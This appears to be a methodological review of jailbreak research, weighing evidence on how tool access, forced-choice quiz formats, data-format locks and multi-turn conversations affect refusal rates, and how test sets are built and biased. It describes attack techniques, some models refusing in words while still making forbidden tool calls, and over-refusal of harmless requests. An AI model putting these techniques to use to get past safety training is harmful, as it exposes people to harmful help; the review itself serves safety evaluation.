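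Comparing all requests avoids this problem and gives a more mixed picture. The rise was large for Qwen3-14B, which failed to refuse 25% of the requests in chat and made unsafe calls on 54%. It was smaller for Llama-3.1-70B, which went from 24% to 29%. The other three models made unsafe calls on fewer requests than they had failed to refuse in chat, partly because some of them seldom called a tool. Command R called one on only 11% of harmful requests, though all of those calls were unsafe. The two figures are also not fully comparable, because a model can fail to refuse in words without carrying out a forbidden action.

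Gupta and colleagues looked inside the models using the same kind of direction as Husieva and Alvarez, this time one that separates harmful from benign chat requests. In four of the five models, the signal along this direction was weaker when tools were available, and in all five a weaker signal predicted an unsafe call (AUROC between 0.76 and 0.86). This fits the idea that refusal generalises poorly to the new format. But restoring the signal to its chat level removed only 13% to 34% of the unsafe calls in four of the models. It removed 90% in Gemma, almost always because the model stopped calling tools. The weakened signal is therefore at best part of the explanation. Gupta and colleagues also changed the wording of the requests when they made tools available, so they say they can't attribute the rest of the gap to the tools specifically.

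In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six larger models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and found runs in all six where the model refused in words but still made a forbidden tool call. Of these runs, 219 occurred under a system prompt that stressed safety, roughly 5% of the adversarial runs with that prompt. They describe the refusal and the call as simultaneous, but they scored the text of the final message, after all tool calls had finished. Some of these models may therefore have fetched the data first and then declined to pass it on, which would still be a failure, though a less strange one.

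Their results on wording give some support to the competition account. They kept the tools and requests the same and used system prompts that were neutral, stressed safety or encouraged tool use. The share of runs without forbidden calls varied across these prompts by 21 to 57 percentage points, depending on the model. Gupta and colleagues found a less regular pattern. Stressing safety lowered the failure rate in all five of their models, but encouraging tool use raised it in only two.

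### The forced-choice experiment

Chen and colleagues (April 2026) provide the best evidence on a deliberately restrictive format. They wrote 300 harmful multiple-choice items in Chinese, 60 each on public order, deception, violence, property crime and privacy, and had them translated into English and checked. Each item has a how-to question and four harmful options. They tested every item in seven formats on 14 models, running Qwen3-8B both with and without its reasoning mode, for a total of 15 model settings.

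Their stricter measure counts a response only if it includes workable steps, concrete procedures or other information that makes the harm substantially easier. The table gives the average over the 15 settings. The figures for the formats between the open question and the explained choice, and for the one that adds a procedure, come from adding up the published counts for the five categories.

| What the prompt contains | Chinese | English |
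|---|---|---|
| Open question | 4.7% | 5.0% |
| Question and options | 8.0% | 10.0% |
| The same, labelled as multiple choice | 20.7% | 23.7% |
| The same, with a request to choose | 35.4% | 33.4% |
| Choice and explanation | 53.4% | 51.7% |
| Choice, explanation and procedure | 33.4% | 47.6% |
| The same, plus any better method | 31.6% | 44.1% |

The rate was more than ten times as high when the model was told to choose an option and explain its choice as when it was given an open question. Listing the options had little effect by itself. Most of the increase came as the instructions to pick one and explain why became more explicit.

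Few of the models were close to the average of about 50%. In the explained-choice format in Chinese, the rate of substantively harmful answers ranged from 1.3% for GPT-5 to 91.3% for Mistral-7B. The average rose from 2.4% to 35.0% across the nine proprietary models, and from 8.3% to 81.0% across the six open-weight settings. A forced choice evidently doesn't defeat refusal training in general, since GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, which reached only 5.0%, kept refusing almost everything.

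A simple competition account does not easily explain the fall in the last two rows. Those prompts keep the forced choice and add more instructions, so the pressure to comply should be at least as great. Yet the Chinese average dropped by 20 points when the prompt also demanded a procedure. Llama-3.1-8B's overall ASR in Chinese fell from 78.0% to 6.0%. Asking for a concrete procedure may make the harm more obvious and restore refusals that the quiz format had suppressed. If so, the models were still sensitive to content inside the forced choice. However, the English average fell by only 4 points at the same step, and nothing in the design explains why results for the translated items differed so much.

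#### What the options contribute

The formats differ in how forceful the instructions are as well as in structure, and the options also bring harmful content with them. To separate these influences, Chen and colleagues ran extra tests on GPT-4o in Chinese, and together with the main results these give a rough two-by-two comparison of overall ASR, which also counts less detailed harmful answers:

| | No instruction to choose or explain | With instructions |
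|---|---|---|
| Without options | 1.0% | 8.7% |
| With options | 1.3% | 31.0% |

The options and the instructions had a large effect together but little effect separately. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because the version without options gives the model nothing to choose from, so its instructions ask for an answer and an explanation. The comparison also covers only one model in one language.

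In another variant, Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4o for just the chosen option, with no explanation, and the rate fell only from 31.0% to 30.0%. They conclude that the demand for an explanation matters less than the presence of harmful options. The result is hard to interpret because their rule for ASR excludes answers that consist of a bare letter. Either GPT-4o wrote out the text of the option or the judges counted bare letters despite the rule. A more informative comparison is with the main format that also requests a choice without an explanation but doesn't insist on the option alone. GPT-4o's rate with that format was 21.7%, about 8 points lower. The two prompts ask for practically the same thing, so insisting on the option alone probably has some effect.

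Chen and colleagues also kept the harmful questions and the explained-choice format but replaced the options with plausible harmless ones. On the four models they tried, the rate of substantively harmful answers fell from 27–71% to 0–2%, and the models went on choosing options. So the quiz format alone doesn't make a model produce harmful answers. But the harmless options both removed the attacker's harmful suggestions and gave the model an acceptable way to complete the task, so the experiment doesn't show which of these changes mattered.

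In the same control, all four models scored lower with the harmful options in place than they did in the main results, although the conditions should have been the same. The difference reached 12 points for Llama-3.1-8B in English, while the published margins of error are about 5 points. Effects of 40 or 50 points are much larger than this discrepancy, but small differences between models may not be reliable.

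#### Items written by models

On the human-written Chinese items, GPT-5's overall ASR peaked at 1.7%, in the explained-choice format. Chen and colleagues then had GPT-5, Qwen3-Max and Gemini-2.5-Flash write 300 Chinese items each. In the same format, GPT-5's ASR reached 82.7% on the items it had written. Claude Sonnet 4's ASR rose from 5.7% on the human-written items to 56.3% on Gemini's, 95.7% on Qwen's and 99.7% on GPT-5's. Claude belongs to none of the three model families, so the explanation can't just be that models are weak against their own writing.

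Since the format was the same, the difference must come from the items. Chen and colleagues suggest that stronger models write harder items, and add that wording, directness and borderline content may contribute. The borderline explanation is plausible because a safety-trained model asked for harmful questions may well produce milder ones, which other models are less likely to refuse. Chen and colleagues report only overall ASR for these items, not the stricter measure, so the 82.7% may include many answers of little practical use.

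Forced choice was also barely necessary on the generated items. When the prompt listed the options from GPT-5's items without an instruction to choose, the rate was 91.3% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 59.7% for GPT-5. When the same items were open questions, both models' rates were 5.3%. Listing the options therefore made a large difference, and requiring a choice could raise Claude's rate only slightly further.

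### Failure-First's results on data formats

The evidence is much thinner for format-lock in the narrower sense, where the model must answer in JSON, YAML, code or a similar format. Failure-First makes the boldest claim, that the attack works on every model it has tested and that the largest models comply every time. The same post advertises the project's assessments, so the project has a commercial interest in alarming results.

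For the large models the claim rests on three scenarios each. Qwen3 Coder, DeepSeek V3.2, Mistral Large 3 and Kimi K2.5 all complied three times out of three, as did GLM-5. The exact 95% interval for three successes out of three starts at the rate *p* for which

*p*³ = 0.025, so *p* ≈ 0.29.

Three out of three is therefore compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 29% to 100%.

Failure-First's other attacks succeeded 94.1% of the time against Mistral Large 3, so three format-lock successes there add almost no evidence that format-lock attacks work better. The other attacks succeeded 52.9% of the time against Qwen3 Coder, and an attack with the same success rate would succeed in all three scenarios about 15% of the time (0.529³ ≈ 0.15). The GLM-5 result is more interesting because the model had never fully complied with the project's standard adversarial prompts, so even a 29% success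 rate would be a real change. With only three scenarios, though, an unusual choice of topics could explain the result.

The project's own figures for three other well-known models contradict the claim of universal success. It ran 25 format-lock scenarios on each, using the vendors' command-line coding tools, so the target was a whole product built for structured work and not a bare model. After it dropped the replies that its grader couldn't classify, these results remained, with partial compliance counted as success:

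| Model | Successes | Rate | Exact 95% interval | The project's two baselines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7 of 23 | 30% | 13–53% | 4% and 11% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 of 19 | 47% | 24–71% | 9% and 25% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5 of 21 | 24% | 8–47% | 2% and 13% |

The baselines are the success rates of other adversarial prompts, from two collections, on the same models. The format-lock success rate is 5 to 10 times the lower baseline. It is roughly double the higher baseline for GPT-5.2 and Gemini and 2.7 times the higher baseline for Claude, and the higher baselines for GPT-5.2 and Gemini fall inside the intervals for the format-lock rates. Neither baseline used the same harmful goals as the format-lock scenarios, so if those scenarios asked for milder things, the rates would differ even if the format had no effect. The project describes the comparison as suggestive and not controlled.

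The project's records are also inconsistent. Its summary gives 205 format-lock transcripts from eight models, but its list of experiments adds up to 235 transcripts and names only seven models. This doesn't change the three results in the table, but it makes the larger totals hard to rely on.

In most of its tests on models with fewer than 3 billion parameters, the models produced the requested structure at least 96% of the time. They never clearly refused, but the grader judged only about half of their replies harmful. The other replies typically filled the structure with vague or placeholder text. The grader made errors, so the exact share is doubtful. Still, a test that checks only whether the output parses as JSON will overcount successful attacks, because a model can complete the structure without providing harmful content.

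### How much the format alone has been shown to do

To attribute an effect to format alone, an experiment must compare prompts that differ in format but make the same request, with the same supplied content and equally forceful instructions. None of these experiments does this for harmful requests. Chen and colleagues come closest, and their results make it very likely that presenting a harmful request as a quiz with harmful options sharply increases compliance in many models. The increase is too large to be explained by measurement error, and it appears in both languages and all five categories of harm. However, their results show the combined effect of the format and everything that changed with it, including the content the attacker supplied.

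It is plausible but unproven that requiring a data format such as JSON overrides refusal in leading models. The tool-call experiments suggest the same effect in some models, most clearly Qwen3-14B, but not in others. Constrained decoding is different because a grammar that contains no refusal prevents the model from refusing, so a 100% compliance rate would not measure its willingness to help.

The missing safety experiment could use the same design as the 44-model test of answer diversity, in which the conditions differed only by one appended clause. Failure-First has proposed such an experiment, which would give the same five models 50 harmful requests, each once in prose and once with a required format.

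## How do evaluators build the test scenarios?

A test scenario consists of a harmful goal and everything the target model reads before it answers. To build one, an evaluator chooses the goal, the number of turns, who writes the messages, whether the writer can adapt them to the target's replies, and what conversation history carries over to the next trial. Most of these choices trade realism against cost or repeatability, and each can change the attack's success rate on the same model.

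### The harmful goals

Evaluators often take harmful goals from public datasets. For the MHJ conversations, Li and colleagues used 240 harmful behaviours from the HarmBench benchmark. Jiang, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Red Queen*, started from BeaverTails, a collection of malicious questions in 14 categories. They grouped similar questions, kept 100 representative ones per category, and had GPT-4o reduce each to a short description of an action. People then checked the descriptions, which gave 1,400 goals. Reusing public goals saves work and lets other teams repeat the test, but developers can also train on them, so a low attack success rate may not carry over to new goals.

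Borrowed goals also repeat one another. When Song and colleagues merged near-identical goals, only 656 of Red Queen's 1,400 remained. Their method is rough, since it found 406 distinct goals in MHJ, although Li and colleagues had used at most 283 (the 240 behaviours plus 43 biology questions). Still, a set with many near-duplicates contains less information than its size suggests, and margins of error based on the raw count will be too small.

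The evaluator should also check that the target refuses each goal when asked outright. When Jiang and colleagues checked ten models, eight answered fewer than 2.5% of the direct requests, but Qwen2-7B answered 10.9% and Mixtral-8×22B answered 23.0%. Without that check, almost a quarter of the goals could have counted as successful attacks on Mixtral, even though it answered them when asked directly.

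Some goals are too hard for the testers. In Li and colleagues' study, the attackers had no technical experience in biosecurity and struggled to get answers to the biology questions in 30 minutes, so the researchers dropped the time limit and stopped after 240 hours of work in total. A low success rate on such goals may reflect the attackers' knowledge more than the model's safety.

### Who writes the messages, and when

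Human attackers can invent new approaches and respond to whatever the model writes, but they are expensive. Li and colleagues say human attacks cost orders of magnitude more than automated ones. Their successful attempts took between 12.6 and 17.3 minutes on average, depending on the defence, not counting failed attempts and review. Most of their attackers had already tested at least three leading language models before release, so the results probably overstate what a casual user could do.

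Models write messages far more cheaply than people do, but a safety-trained model may refuse to write an attack or may drift from the goal. In a comparison by Song and colleagues on Mistral-7B-Instruct, prompting a model to write the attacks gave a success rate of 2%, and fine-tuning the model to write them gave 25%. The choice of writer can matter even when the format stays the same. In the forced-choice study, GPT-5 did far worse on quiz items written by models than on those written by people.

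A script loses realism when its messages don't fit the target's replies. To measure this loss, Song and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini rate how naturally whole conversations flowed, from 0 to 1. Their scripts scored 0.95 with GPT-4.1-mini as the target and 0.71 with Llama-3.1-8B, which tends to refuse briefly and end the discussion. ActorAttack, which writes its messages during the conversation, scored 0.88 and 0.76 with the same targets. On this measure, scripts lose less realism than one might expect, but GPT-4.1-mini was the only rater and also one of the targets.

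The prepared histories in SafeDialBench combine the two approaches. Cao and colleagues had annotators write each message after reading a live reply, so the dialogues keep some of the responsiveness of a live conversation. Experts then reviewed the dialogues in two rounds. The annotators saw replies from only three models, however, so the attacks may suit those models' weaknesses better than other models' weaknesses.

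### Turns, resets and the replies in the history

Longer conversations give an attack more room but cost more to run. If every exchange adds about the same amount of text, *L*, and the target rereads the whole history each time, a conversation of *n* turns requires it to read

*L* × (1 + 2 + … + *n*) = *L* × *n*(*n* + 1) ÷ 2.

The model processes the whole conversation again at each turn, so thirty turns require about 22 times as much processing as six, unless the software can reuse earlier computation. Song and colleagues capped MultiBreak at six turns to control cost. Red Queen's conversations have three to five turns, while MHJ had no limit and its longest conversation has 34. With a low cap, a test can count an attack as failed when it would have succeeded with more turns.

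A reset clears the history before the next trial. In the MHJ tests, a second or third attacker started from scratch, with no knowledge of the earlier attempts. This keeps the attempts separate, but a real attacker would learn from failure. In *Stateful Cooperative Agents Safeguarding LLMs Against Evolving Multi-Turn Attacks* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, every turn is a complete attempt at the goal, reworded in light of the last reply, and the earlier refusals stay in the history. Because ten such turns are ten attempts but a ten-turn gradual escalation is only one, the number of turns alone doesn't show how many attempts the attacker had.

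The evaluator must also decide whose replies go in the history. Jiang and colleagues gave the target a complete prepared scenario and scored only its response to that. This needs one reply per scenario, and every target starts from exactly the same point. The result is conditional, though. It estimates how often a model answers once a conversation has reached a certain stage, without measuring how often the model would let it get there. As a rough approximation,

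chance of success in a live conversation = chance of reaching the last turn × chance of answering there.

If 40% of conversations with a model reach the last turn and the model answers half of those, the measured answer rate is 50% in a test with prepared replies and 20% in a live test.

Li and colleagues removed all the model replies from MHJ before releasing it, so a team that reuses the dataset has only the user's messages. The people who wrote those messages adapted them to the model's replies as they went, but another team runs them as a fixed script.

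### Three ways to build a set

MHJ, Red Queen and MultiBreak represent three different methods: human attackers, templates, and trained generators with a filter.

| | MHJ | Red Queen | MultiBreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the messages | Experienced human attackers | Llama-3.1-70B, from a general template | Three fine-tuned models |
| Size | 537 conversations with 2,912 user messages | 40 scenarios × 1,400 goals = 56,000 items | 10,389 conversations for 2,665 goals |
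| Turns | Up to 34 | 3 to 5, plus single-message versions | 2 to 6 |
| Original use | Adaptive | Scripted, with prepared replies | Scripted, with the target's own replies |
| Main filter | The attack succeeded and passed review | People checked the goals | The attack succeeded on most of the models used for filtering |

Li and colleagues built MHJ in stages. One attacker tried to reach the goal within 30 minutes and rated the attempt as failed, partly successful or fully successful. If it was only partly successful, a second attacker started from scratch. A reviewer checked each full success and, if they rejected it, a third attacker tried and another reviewer checked the result. GPT-4o then filtered the approved attempts. The process produces varied, realistic conversations and few false successes, but it is slow and hard to repeat with different staff.

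For Red Queen, Jiang and colleagues had a model write scenarios in which the user claims a protective motive, based on either their job or a personal relationship. They inserted each of the 1,400 goals into every scenario, which makes the scenarios easy to compare. Combining the user's messages into one also gives a single-message version for comparison. However, the 56,000 items contain only 40 basic wordings, so an awkward sentence in one template affects 1,400 items, and a model could do well by learning to recognise a few dozen stories.

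MultiBreak has much more varied wording than MHJ and took far less human labour per conversation. Its quality depends on an automated loop. Song and colleagues began with 3,010 harmful goals and 2,201 conversations from existing sets, and fine-tuned generator models on those conversations. In each round, the generators wrote new conversations of two to six turns for the remaining goals. Several open models answered them, and two judge models, LLaMA Guard and GPT-4o-mini, voted on whether each attack had succeeded.

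The loop then sorted the conversations using three numbers. The success score *s* is the share of votes for success across all target-judge pairs. The spread *σ* measures how much those votes vary. The faithfulness score *f* measures how similar the conversation's text is to the original goal.

- Accept if *s* ≥ 0.75 and *f* ≥ 0.5.
- Rewrite if *s* < 0.75, *σ* ≥ 0.2 and *f* ≥ 0.5.
- Discard in all other cases.

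Another model rewrote the uncertain conversations to make them clearer and stronger, and those that then reached the success threshold were added to the accepted ones. The accepted conversations became new training data for the generators, and their goals were removed from the pool so that the next round would focus on the remaining goals.

Song and colleagues describe rewriting as a way to rescue borderline cases, but their thresholds make many other conversations eligible too. For yes-or-no votes, *σ* = √(*s*(1 − *s*)). Four target models and two judges give eight votes, so a conversation with one success has *σ* = √(0.125 × 0.875) ≈ 0.33, well above 0.2. A faithful conversation therefore qualified for rewriting if it had succeeded even once, unless a separate rule that looks for refusal phrases had already removed it.

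### What selection does to a success rate

Researchers kept the conversations in MHJ and MultiBreak because the attacks had worked. The published success rates for the MHJ tests imply that attackers failed on 275 of the 960 combinations of goal and defence, and the set includes none of those failures. A high success rate on a set like this therefore results partly from how the researchers chose the conversations.

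Song and colleagues' results suggest how large the effect can be. They gave their fine-tuned generators 50 new goals and tested the resulting two- to six-turn conversations without filtering for success. The one-shot ASR was 16.8% on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, 20.8% on Llama-3.1-8B and 14.8% on Qwen3-8B. On the finished benchmark, with LLaMA Guard as the judge, the same models' rates were 83.3%, 68.2% and 81.1%. The new goals were deliberately unlike the old ones, which may explain some of the gap, and they don't state which judge they used for the smaller test. But Llama's benchmark rate was above 60% with both main judges, so the choice between them can't explain its gap.

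Selection also changed the mix of harms. High-risk regulated advice, which includes medical and financial advice, grew from 8.2% of the original goals to 24.8% of the final set, while fraud and market deception shrank from 20.2% to 8.7%. Song and colleagues plausibly attribute this to some categories being easier to attack than others. A success rate averaged over all the final prompts therefore gives about three times the original weight to regulated advice, which may be easier to attack.

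A filter can also select for judges' mistakes. Song and colleagues used LLaMA Guard and GPT-4o-mini both to build MultiBreak and to judge the main evaluation. In that evaluation, MultiBreak had a higher one-shot attack success rate than four older sets in all ten pairings of target and judge. When they switched to two judges not used in the filtering, an older set had a higher rate than MultiBreak in at least four of the ten pairings. Some of MultiBreak's lead may therefore come from conversations that the original judges wrongly labeled harmful.

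Even so, attacks selected against one model carry over to others to some extent. Song and colleagues built a smaller set of attacks by filtering against gpt-oss-20b alone, then ran it on GPT-5. LLaMA Guard judged 32.4% of the attacks on GPT-5 successful, compared with 0.6% to 8.7% for the older sets. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the new set led the best older set by only three points.

Sets like these are best understood as stress tests. They are useful for finding weaknesses and for checking whether a new version of a model resists attacks that worked on the old one. They do not estimate how often ordinary misuse succeeds, which would be

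Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*p*ᵢ,

where *w*ᵢ is the share of real misuse attempts that resemble scenario *i*, and *p*ᵢ is the chance that such an attempt succeeds. A stress test estimates *p*ᵢ for the scenarios its builders kept, and it usually weights them all equally. It has no information about *w*ᵢ. Ulurmak and Kurban make the same point about open-ended red teaming, which they say cannot show how common failures are without a model of how the cases were sampled.

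### A sound design for format tests

To isolate the effect of a format, an evaluator needs pairs of scenarios that differ only in the format they request. If the structured version demands a record, the plain version should demand a paragraph just as forcefully.

A small example uses two placeholder goals, A (fraud) and B (privacy), each paired with a harmless request on the same topic. The three formats are a paragraph, a record with no way to decline, and the same record that allows "declined" as an entry. The results are invented.

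| Request | Paragraph | Record | Record that permits "declined" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful goal A | Refuses | Answers | Refuses |
| Harmless request on A's topic | Answers | Answers | Answers |
| Harmful goal B | Refuses | Answers | Answers |
| Harmless request on B's topic | Answers | Answers | Refuses |

For goal A, the record stopped the model from refusing, but the model refused again when the record included a way to decline. For goal B, the model answered even when the record included a way to decline, so the lack of that option can't fully explain why it answered. The model also refused a harmless request on B's topic, an over-refusal that testing only harmful requests would not have revealed.

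A real test needs many goals for each kind of harm, and every goal should appear in every format. If each kind of harm appeared in only one format, the evaluator couldn't separate the effect of the format from the effect of the topic. A test with five kinds of harm, twenty goals for each, a harmless version of every goal, and three formats has 600 prompts.

Matched pairs also make the analysis simple. Suppose the model answers 10 of 100 harmful goals in a paragraph and 25 in a record, including 7 that it answers in both formats. It then answers 3 goals only in a paragraph and 18 only in a record, so the format's net effect is (18 − 3) ÷ 100, or 15 percentage points. If format made no difference, those 21 goals should split about evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 18 to 3 would occur by chance about 0.15% of the time.

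Chen and colleagues show why the refusal option is worth including. When they added it as a fifth option to their English quiz items that asked for a choice and an explanation, GPT-4o's ASR fell from 34.3% to 1.3%, but Llama-3.1-8B's fell only from 70.0% to 64.7%. Llama chose the refusal option 2.0% of the time and refused without using it in another 33.3% of cases. The lack of a listed refusal seems to have mattered a great deal for GPT-4o, but the comparison isn't entirely neutral because listing the option also indicates that refusing is allowed.

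The harmless requests show whether a model refuses too much. When Chen and colleagues first trained Llama-3.1-8B to refuse harmful quiz items, they used only harmful examples, and the model began refusing harmless quizzes too. On a test with only harmful items, this would have looked like an improvement in safety. For forced choices, the evaluator should also vary the order of the options. After a shuffle, GPT-4o picked the same answer in 66.7% of the cases where it complied both times, well above the 25% expected by chance but low enough that order may still have had some effect.

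### What a report must state

For multi-turn tests, Ulurmak and Kurban ask for four details:

- The maximum number of turns.
- Whether the attacker can see hidden policy signals, which might include a safety filter's verdict.
- Whether the conversation resets between trials.
- Whether success means one harmful reply or a completed harmful task.

The definition of success matters most when an attack gathers information piece by piece. One test might count the first harmful detail as a success, while another might require a full set of usable instructions, so the same transcript could be a success in one and a failure in the other. Access to signals hidden from ordinary users also matters, because an attacker who can see why a message failed can correct it faster than an ordinary user could.

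Ulurmak and Kurban also list what any safety test should specify: the behaviour it treats as harmful, the attacker's access, the number of attempts and the stopping rule, the judge and how it treats partial answers, the effect on harmless requests, and the exact system tested, including the model version, system prompt, sampling settings and any tools. They want evaluators to fix the number of attempts before testing, since otherwise a team could pick whichever number gives the result it prefers.

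Reports should add two facts missing from the four-item list: whose replies filled the history, and whether the builders selected scenarios that had already succeeded. If so, readers need to know which models and judges the builders used to filter them. These details are especially important because safety researchers often withhold their test items. Chen and colleagues plan to release their prompt formats, code and judging instructions but not the full set of harmful questions, so another team would have to use its own questions to repeat their method.

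## Is a conversation more dangerous than a single message?

Evaluators often report that multi-turn attacks succeed more often than single messages, and many conclude that conversation itself weakens refusal. To test that conclusion, a comparison has to hold fixed the harmful goal, the content the attacker supplies and the number of attempts, all of which normally change along with the number of turns. What remains is

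Δ = *p*(success | several turns) − *p*(success | one message).

If Δ is large, tests that use only single messages miss a weakness, and refusal training needs to include conversations. If Δ is close to zero, multi-turn attacks may still beat direct requests, but only because their content is different or they involve more attempts. An attacker could then do as well by putting the same content in one message.

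### Comparisons that change several things at once

Guo, Xu and Ritter (2026), in *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions*, tested 132 harmful scenarios both by stating the whole goal in one message and by having a model play a malicious user over several turns. The harm score rose from 9.85% with one message to 86.36% over several turns on Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.76% to 42.42% on Qwen3-4B, and from 0% to 14.39% on GPT-5-mini.

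These differences are large, but the number of turns was not the only thing that changed. Each conversation followed a plan, averaging about four steps, that broke the goal into smaller requests. The simulated user also read each reply before writing the next message. Guo and colleagues kept only scenarios whose goals split naturally into at least three stages, which favours the conversations. The planned conversations got more out of these models than blunt requests did, but the additional turns may have caused only part of the gain.

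Extra turns can also give an attacker extra attempts. *AutoAdv* (2025) reports a success rate of 86% over five adaptive turns, against 35% for a single turn. Five independent attempts, each with a 35% chance of success, would succeed at least once about 88% of the time (1 − 0.65⁵). Real attempts at the same goal aren't independent, so five retries would probably succeed less often, but they could still explain much of the gap. Zhang and colleagues found that the ranking of multi-turn attacks changed substantially once they controlled budgets and judges.

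One type of attack can also account for most of the difference in average success rates. *APort Vault* (2026) tested AI agents that authorise payments and counted an attack as successful only if the payment went through. At the middle difficulty levels, 10 of 38,204 single-turn attempts and 130 of 36,436 multi-turn attempts succeeded across all seven attack categories, making the multi-turn rate about 14 times as high. But 112 of the 130 multi-turn successes came from one category, a cluster of similar attacks built on forged receipts. Without that category, the multi-turn rate is only about twice the single-turn rate, and the comparison is based on just 18 multi-turn successes and 9 single-turn successes.

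Other work with agents found no consistent difference. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) compared refusal after a single exchange with refusal at the end of a longer task. Across eight models, the two rates differed by 6.3 percentage points on average. Four models refused more in the longer task and four refused less. The two evaluations were built independently, so the paper doesn't present this as a controlled comparison.

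### The same text, whole and in pieces

Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models*, came much closer to holding the content fixed. Each of their attacks disguised a harmful goal with a word-substitution code. They sent the full text as one message, then sent nearly the same text split across several messages. They labelled the results of 382 attacks by hand, leaving out replies they found ambiguous. The attacks targeted eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, all long since superseded.

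On average, the single messages succeeded 21.0% of the time and the conversations 24.1%, a net difference of about a dozen successes over 382 attacks. The more effective form also varied by model. Of the attacks that worked on Claude 3 Opus in at least one form, 41.7% worked only as a conversation and 8.3% only as a single message. For GPT-3.5, a third of these attacks worked only as a single message and none only as a conversation.

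Gibbs and colleagues ran each prompt only once in each form, and they acknowledge that random variation could account for some of these differences. It could account for many of them. Suppose form made no difference and every run had a 24% chance of success. A prompt would then have a 2 × 0.24 × 0.76 ≈ 0.36 chance of succeeding in exactly one form and a 1 − 0.76² ≈ 0.42 chance of succeeding in at least one. About 86% of the prompts that succeeded at all would therefore have succeeded in only one form. Real prompts vary in strength, which lowers that figure, but a large share of one-form successes isn't by itself evidence that form matters.

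An uneven split between the two forms is better evidence, but the samples are small. There were about 48 attacks per model, and the Claude 3 Opus percentages match 5 and 1 out of 12. If only 12 attacks succeeded, a split at least as uneven as 5 to 1 would occur by chance 22% of the time.

Some attacks also failed because the model did not understand the request. GPT-3.5 understood 25.0% of the coded requests when they came in one message and 16.7% when they were split across a conversation. Among only the attacks that a model understood, the average success rate was 28.7% for single messages and 36.1% for conversations. This suggests that using multiple turns has a larger effect on models that can follow the code, though the two filtered groups no longer contain the same attacks.

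The form of the attack affected safety filters too. One filter built on GPT-4 let through 51.8% of the single-message attacks and none of the conversations. It blocked a conversation if it flagged any message in it, so each extra message gave it another chance to block the attack. It also flagged 96.1% of harmless conversations written in the same code, so it would have been useless in practice.

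This experiment tests the effect of dividing an attack across several messages rather than escalating gradually. The early messages are fragments of a code, so they don't develop a topic or ask the model to grant a small request first. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether gradual persuasion works. Gibbs and colleagues point out that gradual attacks such as Crescendo are hard to convert into a single message, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of using multiple turns.

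### More turns in MultiBreak

Song and colleagues compared conversations of two to six turns with single-message attacks on the same goals. The conversations had higher one-shot success rates, and the gap grew with the number of turns. In the five categories of harm where single messages did worst, six-turn conversations raised the rate by up to 44.8 points.

The goals match within each group, but the attacks were chosen differently. MultiBreak's conversations had already passed its success filter. The single messages came from a different attack generator, and Song and colleagues describe no similar filter for them. The comparison would therefore probably favour the conversations even if the number of turns had no effect, because they were selected for success and the single messages appear not to have been.

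Picking the five lowest categories exaggerates the gain further, because a measured rate can be low partly by chance. Suppose 26 categories all had the same true success rate, and the measured rates varied by chance, with a standard deviation of eight points. The five lowest would then average about 11 points below the true rate, and any fresh measurement would look like an improvement.

Song and colleagues' unfiltered test on 50 new goals allows a fairer comparison because they also sent the original requests as single messages and generated some longer conversations.

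| Target model | Original request | 2–6 turns | 7–10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 14.0% | 16.8% | 17.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.0% | 14.8% | 16.8% |

Here the conversations gain 3 to 13 points, and longer ones do not consistently beat shorter ones. A rate of 8% on 50 requests means four successes, with an exact 95% interval of 2% to 19%. The gains may not come from the use of multiple turns, because a generator trained to write attacks had reworked each request and added content to it.

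### Taking the history away

In *Automating Deception* (late 2025), Kumarappan and Mujoo sent models the same final request with and without the preceding conversation. They found that including the conversation raised the attack success rate by as much as 32 percentage points for GPT models but barely changed it for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku. For two of the GPT models, it lowered the success rate on offensive content.

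This is good evidence that earlier context can change the answer to a fixed request, and that the effect depends on the model and the kind of harm. It doesn't isolate the effect of using several turns, because removing the history also removes everything the attacker said in it. An attacker might supply the same background in one long message. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested this by putting each of five successful Crescendo conversations into a single message, and the attack generally still worked.

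Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, tested how much of the conversation history a successful attack needs. They dropped the earliest user messages, sent the rest unchanged in a new conversation, and let the target model write new replies. On average, about half the messages were enough to reach the original level of success. For more than half of the two-turn attacks, the last message was enough by itself.

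That figure probably understates how much history matters. Wei and colleagues measured the shortest replay that worked, so one lucky short replay lowers the result. If every replay had a 50% chance of working, regardless of length, the shortest working replay of a five-turn attack would average 37% of the conversation, counting only attacks where some replay worked. Wei and colleagues say repeated replays would give more robust estimates. They also distinguish recovering an attack from discovering it, since an attacker may have needed the early turns to work out what to ask later.

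### Conversations condensed into one message

Multi-turn attacks often don't get much weaker when someone condenses them into a single message, which suggests that the exchange itself is often not essential. *One-Shot is Enough* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, ACL 2025) found this by condensing the 537 human-written MHJ conversations into single structured messages, with three versions of each, and testing them on four models.

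| Target model | Original conversation | Single message, range of three versions | Best of the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.5% | 68.2–85.8% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.5% | 83.2–88.6% | 95.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 67.0% | 59.2–63.1% | 70.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 80.1% | 86.8–88.8% | 95.9% |

The last column, which Ha and colleagues emphasise, gives the single message three attempts and the conversation one. There, the single message does better on every model, by up to 17.5 points. With one attempt each, the single message did better in six of the twelve comparisons and worse in the other six. Averaged over the three versions, the single message was seven or eight points ahead on GPT-4o and Mistral-7B, two behind on GPT-4o mini and five behind on Llama-3-70B.

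Ha and colleagues also counted how often a reply received the maximum harmfulness score, and the conversations still had a higher rate than the single message in ten of the twelve comparisons. On GPT-4o mini, the rate was 31.7% for the conversations and between 15.6% and 22.9% for the single message. A model that answers several questions in one reply may give less detail on each, which would produce this pattern even if the model were equally willing to help in both cases.

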